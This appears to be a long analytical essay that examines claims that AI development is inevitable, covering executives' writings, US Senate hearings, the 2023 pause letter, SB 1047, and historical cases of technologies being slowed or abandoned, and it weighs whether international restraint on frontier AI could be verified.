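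When the essay describes people acting, it describes humanity as a whole. Altman writes that after thousands of years of discovery "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips that run AI. The long timescale and the word "we" obscure decisions that a small number of people made over a short period. OpenAI's leaders decided to train larger and larger models, Microsoft's executives agreed in 2019 to invest a first billion dollars, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A different decision at any of these points would at least have changed the timing.

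This is limited evidence, since people say that penicillin worked without meaning that nobody chose to test it, and any thousand-word history of technology will leave out the committees involved. Altman was confident that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be invented, perhaps in a few thousand days and possibly later. He also urged people to build more infrastructure, which they could refuse to do, and warned that without enough of it AI would remain scarce and become a cause of wars.

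Barkett also proposes a cause. Altman and Amodei run rival companies and have very different temperaments, so he thinks their essays resemble each other because of the position the companies occupy. Two essays cannot support much of that explanation. Barkett chose them because they belong to the same genre, and almost anyone writing about the benefits of a product he sells will pass quickly over the drawbacks. Barkett acknowledges that he has no comparable company to test the idea against and no evidence about how readers responded.

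### Scoring the executives

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, covered more authors and tried to measure what they wrote. He began with 19 people who decide how AI is funded and built, including the heads of the leading AI companies and partners in the venture capital firms that back them. He found 32 suitable texts published since 2017 and kept 14, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject.

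He then marked individual sentences with codes. Some codes stand for beliefs, such as the belief that technology will create a near-perfect world, and others for ways of answering a worry, such as admitting a risk or dismissing the critic. Each code counts once or twice, depending on how central he thought it was. The main score for a text is

adherence = P − A

where P is the weighted number of sentences per 1,000 words that express or defend excessive trust in technology, and A is the same for sentences that oppose it. Suppose a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, which count double, and four that put efficiency first, which count once. That is three and two per 1,000 words, so together they add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 to P. Another score, the smaller of P and A divided by their sum, runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly balanced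 one.

Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13, the author admitted at least one risk, then justified it, played it down or proposed a fix that preserved confidence in technology. The exception was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who admitted no risks. Five of the seven authors scored as more favorable in their later text than in their earlier one. Sundar Pichai of Google, for example, was slightly critical in 2020, when he explained why AI needed regulation, and strongly favorable in 2025. Pérez-Urbina cautions that such a change may reflect the audience or the occasion more than a change of mind.

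The figure of ten in 14 covers anyone who treats technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, not only those who call it inevitable. An author who thinks technology matters more than anything else but could easily be stopped gets the same mark as one who thinks nobody can stop it. Pérez-Urbina also set the weights himself, and another reader might have set them differently.

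Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett reads it as treating the arrival of advanced AI as historically inevitable. Pérez-Urbina cites it as an example of "benign techno-optimism", partly because Amodei contradicts the idea that technology brings progress by itself. Barkett relies heavily on a passage where Amodei writes "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but that passage is about humanity's movement toward democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei hedged even that. The two readings are compatible if they concern different claims. Amodei more or less assumed that somebody would build powerful AI, perhaps as early as 2026, but he thought what people would get out of it was unsettled.

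### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter whose signers asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They disputed the claim that AI was inevitable by pointing out that societies had held back other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

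No leading laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google said that it was training a new model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Pérez-Urbina writes that of his 19 influential people, only Musk signed. The letter would have given a director in the game of the five laboratories little reason to think that holding back had become safer, because hardly anyone whose conduct mattered had promised anything, and Musk, the most prominent person who had, was preparing to compete.

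Pérez-Urbina goes too far in taking the missing signatures as a sign that the executives disagreed with the prevailing concern about safety. Two months later Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An executive could accept the danger and still refuse to stop because he expected his rivals to carry on or because he preferred to be ahead, and the signatures are not enough to tell which reason applied.

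### The genie in the Senate

The Senate held the first of six hearings on AI oversight in May 2023, while the letter was still news. Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyzes all six, which continued into 2024 and included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of a few lines each into themes, and three stood out: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. She argues that people from the technology industry brought these beliefs to the hearings, that senators adopted them, and that believing AI was inevitable led senators to see slowing it as impossible.

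Executives and senators both described AI as unavoidable, but the quotations do not show that either group learned this from the other. Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" at the first hearing, in May, before William Dally of Nvidia made his remark about the genie at the third, in September. Booker could have known the metaphor without hearing it from a chip company, because politicians and companies had already used it in the encryption dispute 30 years earlier.

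Leach also says the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. On her own list, eight of the 21 were serving executives of technology companies. The others included publishers, broadcasters, a state election official, former employees of AI companies, and two computer scientists who had signed the pause letter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell, who wanted to slow AI development, used one of the most deterministic images in the hearings. He put the value of artificial general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

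The executives also disagreed on regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. At the same hearing, Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. Leach chose passages that illustrate her themes, and she reports neither a count of such statements nor coding by a second reader. She also has no comparison group, such as hearings on a technology that nobody called inevitable, so it is hard to tell whether the senators would have acted differently had they never heard the claim.

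Leach's main example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, who said at the second hearing, in July, that he did not think a pause would happen. She concludes that the logic of inevitability made him unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting the companies' power. But Blumenthal then compared the industry to a gold rush in which "there are no rules" and few law enforcers to prevent crimes. That reads more like a complaint about missing regulation than an argument that regulation is useless.

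Blumenthal's next step supports this reading, because it assumed that policy could affect AI. On September 8, about six weeks after the remark, he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, or used AI in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, would need a license from an independent oversight body. The body could audit these companies and make testing before release and incident reporting conditions of a license. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company. The framework also called for export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries.

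Part of Leach's argument still holds. Neither senator proposed a limit on the pace of development, so the expectation that nobody would pause may have narrowed their options to licensing before they began work. She also sees a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI, as unstoppable but also so fragile that careless rules would stall it. Both can be true only if rules would stall American companies while foreign ones carried on, which is the race argument. Dally made that argument explicitly when he urged the senators to weigh security against "preserving the U.S. lead".

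The framework never became law, but beliefs about the future of technology may have mattered less than the difficulty of passing any legislation in Congress. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and few people attribute that to a belief that data collection is inevitable. The European Union's legislators heard many of the same warnings about falling behind and still adopted the AI Act in 2024, although it did not include a pause either.

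In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for the same ideas in official policy in several countries and admitted that it was "unclear how exactly" these ideas reach policymakers. They also found deterministic language outside the industry, in one text each from Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the present harms of AI. This applies the word "deterministic" too broadly. A forecast amounts to a futility claim only if it leaves no way to avoid the outcome, but MIRI predicts catastrophe unless governments create an "off switch", which is a warning like Panetta's, and DAIR insists that people may refuse to build a technology at all.

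### Two decisions on the record

Hearings record what people say to each other, but official explanations of a decision are better evidence of whether a claim of inevitability influenced it. Those explanations include only the reasons officials were willing to give.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study AI models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are public. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Meta, for example, had been giving away the weights of its Llama models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report on July 30, 2024, and recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being.

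The claim that AI will spread is unusually strong for models whose weights have been posted, since nobody can recall the copies. Dally had used the same fact in the Senate, where he said that AI software could go anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". It means that restrictions on models already released would come too late, but it is also a reason to take more care before releasing others, because a mistake would be permanent.

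NTIA's staff therefore considered marginal risk rather than treating the spread of models as decisive. They asked how much more harm people could do with open weights than with closed models or older tools such as search engines, which is close to the comparison needed to support a claim that restrictions are futile. They judged the evidence too weak to justify restrictions and also too weak to rule them out in the future. They weighed the benefits of restrictions against the costs, including the possibility that users might turn to foreign models and that the United States might lose influence if it acted alone. They advised the government to keep collecting evidence, decide in advance what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to impose limits. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, which made the concern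 about foreign models stronger than it had been the previous July.

California's legislature went further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that no public model was known to have passed. The bill would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

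OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. This was a race argument in which the rival was another state or country. The industry was again divided. After the legislature softened the bill, Anthropic wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill.

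Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he clearly had the industry's arguments in mind. But his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. He thought this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and he wanted rules that took account of where and how people used a system. He called AI a "fast-moving technology" and concluded that regulation had to be adaptable. He did not write that regulation was futile, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

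Newsom's veto message does not show whether he objected to the bill's design or simply feared losing companies, since either motive would have given him reason to call for better-designed rules. His later conduct suggests that the objection to the design was at least partly sincere. A year to the day after the veto, he signed a narrower bill by Wiener that required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

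## Technologies that were slowed or abandoned

The signers of the 2023 pause letter cited human cloning as a technology that societies had held back. Longer lists of such cases had appeared in 2022, when some of the people most worried about AI began asking whether anyone could slow it down.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, complained that people in her field would happily try to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious. She argued that restraint is ordinary and that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She listed about ten kinds of valuable technology that she guessed people had drastically slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including fracking, geoengineering and new recreational drugs. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from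 the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

Grace also thought that the economic pressure behind technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. She suspected her colleagues of treating any pressure above zero as unlimited, and therefore dismissing temporary delays. People who reason this way can easily turn an invention claim into a futility claim.

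AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition. It covers cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm other people. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then studied the most promising. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three they had investigated by late 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers on purpose. The researchers valued geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

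AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. The post's biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies that were held back. For example, an earlier Covid vaccine would have saved many lives, but its maker might not have earned much more from it. The post also does not treat all restraint as wise, and calls America's nuclear safety rules a grave mistake.

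*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists promising technologies that people delayed or abandoned for any reason. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas graded a longer list of candidates on how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to AGI, and he described the grades as subjective. Some entries are weaker examples of restraint than they seem. For example, he mentions a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have found that the shoguns only restricted guns, and that many farmers kept them to scare off animals.

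### Choosing the cases

A list of successes cannot show how often restraint succeeds, just as Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries could not show how many possible inventions were never made. Thierry (2026), a climate researcher, answered claims that AI is inevitable with a popular thread about ten or so technologies that societies had stopped or scaled back, but left out the attempts that failed. On the other side, *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) cites failed attempts, including Catholic monarchs' efforts to control the printing press and British laws meant to keep industrial machinery from leaving the country. If people had tried to restrain a hundred technologies and succeeded with twenty, both sides could still find many accurate examples.

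Maas argues that successful restraint is easy to overlook because people remember the weapons governments built better than the ones they decided against. People also tend to assume, in hindsight, that an abandoned technology would never have worked. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how many cases have been forgotten.

Nuclear weapons are unusual because historians can count the attempts as well as the successes. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 weapons programs. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so 21 to 28 programs, or roughly 70 percent, ended without a bomb. Some of these were little more than discussions, so the share of serious efforts that stopped is probably lower.

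### Asilomar and Dolly

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join genes from animal viruses to bacterial DNA.

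About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and a few experiments remained off-limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in June 1976. It could cut off funding to laboratories that broke them, while private companies complied voluntarily.

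The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and no violation has come to light. The rules that followed were harder to keep, because by then several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco admitted that they had used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. In 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory because it needed a room secure enough for its experiments. The team lost to a group that included the startup Genentech, which had built its gene from chemicals and so avoided the strictest rules. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as researchers found little sign of danger, and insulin from bacteria reached patients in the early 1980s. The scientists at Asilomar had always meant to continue the research, so their case supports pacing a technology better than banning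 it.

Britain and dozens of other countries banned the use of cloning to make human babies within a few years of the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996. Scottish researchers had produced Dolly by transferring the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg, which succeeded once in 277 attempts. Negotiations at the United Nations for a binding treaty failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, and the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005 instead. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, although the Food and Drug Administration claims the authority to stop it.

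Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby in the thirty years since Dolly the sheep. A company linked to a religious sect announced one in 2002 but never offered proof. Scientists in Shanghai cloned two monkeys in 2017, so human cloning is probably now possible. But there has been little incentive to try it, because most animal clones die before or soon after birth and people who want children usually have better options. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil concede that cloning appears to be a real counterexample to their view. They add that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint shows little about technologies that bring advantages quickly.

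### Fifteen to 25 nuclear states

Physicists tried to restrain nuclear research before anyone had a bomb. In 1939 Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret from Germany, but a French team published anyway. American journals began to hold back papers in 1940 and recorded who had submitted what so that researchers could claim credit later. Grace suggests a similar arrangement for AI research. Fear of a German bomb also drove the American bomb project, although Germany had given up on a large-scale weapons effort by 1942.

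In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted" by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also imagined a future president facing 15, 20 or 25 of them. Today there are nine. Kennedy had added the condition "unless we are successful", and he was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He meant his warning to change what people did, as Panetta later did with his warning about cyberattacks, though people often cite Kennedy's remark as a failed prediction.

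Many countries held back from nuclear weapons, for different reasons. Sweden gave up a serious program in the 1960s. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on American military protection, to end theirs. South Africa built six bombs and took them apart around 1990, as apartheid was ending. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, all but five members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, countries that sold nuclear equipment began to coordinate their export controls. Governments have also used force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025.

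The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system has had serious failures. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq mostly checked the material that Iraq had declared, and they missed a secret program partly housed at the same sites. The agency then sought wider powers. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker found that the strongest widely used inspection system for each of three types of treaty had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had failed badly.

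The first attempt at international control of nuclear technology was the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. It would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how AI researchers use this episode as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates that lesson, since it also let five countries keep their weapons and nearly every other country joined it.

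Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil consider nuclear weapons the real test of whether people can control technology, because no other technology does the same job. They count nuclear weapons as a failure of control, since many countries built bombs and kept them. They are right that control did not prevent the bomb's invention or lead the original nuclear powers to give it up. The claim that the bomb would inevitably spread has held up much less well, since most countries that could have built one have not done so in more than fifty years.

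### Lasers, airliners and maize

In 1995 a Chinese arms company was marketing the ZM-87, a laser that could reportedly damage the eyes of soldiers 3 kilometers away. The US Army was also developing a laser that could blind people. Sweden, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for a ban, and in October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna agreed to one. The protocol forbids using lasers designed to blind people permanently, and selling or giving them to anyone else. The Pentagon canceled the Army's laser that same month. The ban took effect in 1998, and armies have not fielded such weapons in large numbers since.

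The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections and doesn't clearly forbid countries to develop or stockpile the weapons. It has probably held because armies gave up little. Soldiers have many other ways to disable an enemy and may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Still, governments banned the weapon before it had users who would defend it, as Winner and Collingridge would have advised if governments were sure about the harm.

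The race argument was much more prominent in the case of supersonic airliners. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and in 1963 Kennedy committed the United States to building a faster rival. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance of sonic booms by producing 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Environmental groups campaigned against the American plane, and economists doubted it would be profitable. Congress ended its funding in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

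Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines flew it, with 14 planes in total. The United States lost the race to build a supersonic airliner and was better off for it. Concorde's high fuel consumption would probably have kept it rare anyway, but the US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land limited it further by closing routes across America. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to replace the ban with a noise limit. By September 2026, Thierry notes, the government was easing the 53-year-old ban for jets that could pass a noise test.

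Genetically modified crops come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same companies offered similar seeds in the United States and Europe. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and modified varieties now make up more than 90 percent of the country's maize and soybeans. In Europe the seeds arrived just after the scandal over "mad cow" disease, when people had little faith in official assurances about food. In 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union granted none from late 1998 until 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled against the delay in 2006. Since 2015 each member country has been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow one modified type of maize commercially, mostly in Spain.

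Europe's limited planting of genetically modified crops is the best evidence in the record that policy and public opinion can change how far a technology spreads. But Europe has restricted growing these crops more than using them. Its farmers feed their animals millions of tons of imported soybeans a year, most of them genetically modified.

### Two failures

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing, making and stockpiling germ weapons. It then expanded its own program. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise, employed tens of thousands of people to work on plague, smallpox and anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Outside governments learned the scale of the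 program only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so it had no way to check the Soviet account of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of American companies and defense laboratories. Mistrust also shaped the Soviet program. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that the American program continued in secret and used that assumption to justify their own.

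Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Even so, Syria used nerve gas again in 2017, four years after joining. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the chemical and nuclear treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because both combine legal duties with inspection.

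The other failure did not require a government. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. An international summit had declared in 2015 that such work would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support, and Chinese guidelines already forbade it. No regulator stopped him from recruiting couples, editing embryos and arranging pregnancies, although several foreign scientists knew about his plans. A third edited child was born in 2019.

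The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos did not prevent the births of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, but it may have prevented others. Scientists around the world condemned He, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China then made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime. Nobody has publicly claimed another birth since. But the pressure to edit embryos remains, and in 2025 American startups began raising money to research it.

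### How AI compares

The table compares the eight cases with frontier AI on five features that affect how hard a technology is to restrain. The entries are rough judgments of how things stood when people were deciding whether to restrain each technology.

| Technology | Private profit | Military value | Ease of copying | Visibility to inspectors | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High, but years away | Some | Easy for trained biologists | Low | Many laboratories |
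| Human cloning | Small | None | Difficult | Low until a birth | Some laboratories |
| Nuclear weapons | Almost none | Very high | Difficult, needs rare material | High for fuel plants | Dozens of states |
| Blinding lasers | Small | Modest | Easy for an arms industry | Low | Several states |
| Supersonic airliners | Doubtful | Little | Difficult | Impossible to hide | A few states |
| Modified crops | High | None | Easy, since seeds reproduce | High, by a simple test | A few large seed companies |
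| Biological weapons | None | High | Easy for trained biologists | Low | Many states |
| Edited babies | Small at first | None | Easy for trained biologists | Low until a birth | Many laboratories |
| Frontier AI | Very high | High | Training is difficult, copying is trivial | High for data centers, low for what they run | A few companies, mostly in two countries |

Restraint lasted for decades where the people giving up the technology had little use for it, as with blinding lasers, or where violations were easy to see, as with airliners and crops. Nuclear weapons were extremely useful, but making the fuel takes large plants that inspectors can watch. Restraint failed badly with biological weapons, which were valuable to generals and easy to hide. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the idea that people cheat when cheating is worthwhile and unlikely to be caught.

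Companies have a stronger commercial incentive to continue developing AI than they had with the other technologies. Maas observes that several abandoned technologies needed years of costly work before they could earn anything. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they build the next one. AI Impacts also expected companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and noted that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The American commissioners who rejected a ban on autonomous weapons in 2021 had already said they expected AI to have great military value.

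The other three features depend on whether people are training a model or running a finished one, a distinction Barnett (2026) makes in *The Closing Window*. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wants governments to be able to halt AI, not Matthew Barnett, who wrote with Besiroglu and Erdil and wants to speed it up.) Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but anyone who has the finished model can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone. Controlling a dangerous model before training is therefore something like controlling nuclear fuel, but after its weights spread it is more like controlling a germ that anyone can grow.

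### The sceptics' reply

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in an essay that people can easily give up a technology when something else works about as well. In their view, countries that reject nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, but nothing can replace a machine able to do any job. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". The essay is therefore also a recruiting pitch, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

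The point about substitutes is strong, but restrictions sometimes lead companies to develop them. Makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, long insisted that they had no workable alternative. The chemical company DuPont stopped most of its research on replacements around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when a treaty looked likely. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and nearly every country has since phased out CFCs. Whether AI has an adequate substitute depends on what governments want to restrain. Existing models might provide much of what people want from a more dangerous one, and Peter Barnett would let people keep using them.

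Some of the historical evidence in the Mechanize essay is also weak. The essay claims that the United States prosecuted developers of encryption and that its export controls collapsed within five years. But the government investigated Philip Zimmermann and never charged him, and the controls slowed the use of encryption abroad for most of the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues allow that "delaying or regulating" a technology may be possible. They therefore make an invention claim, and their futility claim holds only if delay is worthless.

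Another reply is that the restrained technologies were easier to monitor. AI software is harder to track than missiles, but the machines that produce it are not. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this concentration and would also ban research into ways of making chips that nobody could track. Despite their deep distrust of each other, the Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the START treaties.

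Inspectors who can find a data center may still not know what it is being used for. AI Impacts pointed out that a center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Engineers have proposed ways to tell training from other work without exposing a company's secrets, but Peter Barnett reports that these must move beyond prototypes before they could withstand a determined government.

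Inspection also becomes harder over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Estimates of the improvement range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same result would take about 410 chips after five years at the slowest rate, or about 28 chips after two years at the fastest. A government could try to restrict the research, but research is much harder to inspect than a building.

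Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled how a related problem would affect a pause between two countries. In his model, the leader is six months ahead and both sides stop developing stronger models, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later, because it would have many more chips. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. With Gan's numbers, the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the beginning. The scenario is invented, but it shows why a pause that works at first might not keep working.

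Pessimists can also point to *AI is already here* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026), which argues that people seldom negotiate the terms of a technology before it becomes part of daily life. Asilomar and the laser ban are exceptions, but those decisions came at an earlier stage than AI has now reached. The CFC treaty came when the gases were already in refrigerators all over the world, though, so late restraint is possible when people can keep most of the benefit.

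### Which claims survive

The historical record weakens the claim that invention is inevitable less than it weakens other claims of inevitability. People built nuclear bombs, blinding lasers and supersonic airliners, developed genetically modified crops, and edited human embryos that were carried to birth. In most of these cases, restraint came only after the technology worked. Exceptions include weapons such as Teller's giant bomb, which was never built, and possibly human cloning. These exceptions show that people don't build everything they can, but they give little reason to expect that nobody will ever build a very useful machine.

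The claim that a technology must spread once it exists is false as a general rule. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, though Kennedy feared that as many as 25 might have them, and genetically modified crops are common in the American Midwest but hardly grown in France. The claim is still a good forecast for technologies that are useful and cheap to copy, including any AI model whose weights are public. The claim that a technology's pace cannot be slowed is also false as a general rule, because deliberate restraint has delayed technologies by between seven months and half a century.

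The general claim that restraining technology is futile also fails, because outcomes differed greatly between places that restrained a technology and places that didn't. Anyone who says that restraining AI is futile therefore has to show what makes AI different. The best candidates are its profits and the ease of copying a finished model. Both are serious reasons, but they apply much less to training new models, which a few companies do in buildings that satellites can see.

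Past cases of restraint cannot show how effective restraint on AI would need to be. AI Impacts notes that the dangers of most past technologies grew with the number of copies, so two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one. By that measure, holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine counts as a success, but nine AI systems would be far too many if a single one could cause a global catastrophe.

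## The race with China and the fight over AI regulation in 2025

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize published the fullest case for AI's inevitability, citing the printing press and encryption as technologies that nobody could stop. By then American politicians and executives had spent most of a year warning that rules on AI would let China win the AI race. The politicians warned that governments could easily stop AI, which the Mechanize founders held to be impossible.

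### A stream running downhill

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that still reaches the valley floor when people put barriers in its way.

Part of their argument is close to Heilbroner's and Merton's, that technologies arrive in a fixed order and tend to appear soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminum, by running a current through aluminum oxide dissolved in a molten mineral. The essay applies this to AI, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The essay also points out that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency and professional armies when they met in 1519, after more than 10,000 years apart. It concludes that a problem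 often has only one efficient solution.

The rest of the argument is about competition. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think full automation would remove the same limit in nearly every job, and that companies and countries that refuse it will fall behind. They conclude that "Autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created", and that the only choice is whether to speed this up or leave it to others.

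This combines an invention claim with a spread claim, but it is not a pace claim, since they concede that people could delay the outcome. They argue against delay because they expect automation to bring abundance and cures for disease. That may be true, but it is a judgment about what is good, and the history of aluminum has no bearing on it.

Luke Drago replied section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He also has a stake in the matter, as a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs who wants companies to build AI that assists workers. His best historical objection concerns the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that civilizations developed independently. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built a paved causeway more than sixty miles long and walked along it. Historians often explain this by the lack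 of oxen and horses, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts.

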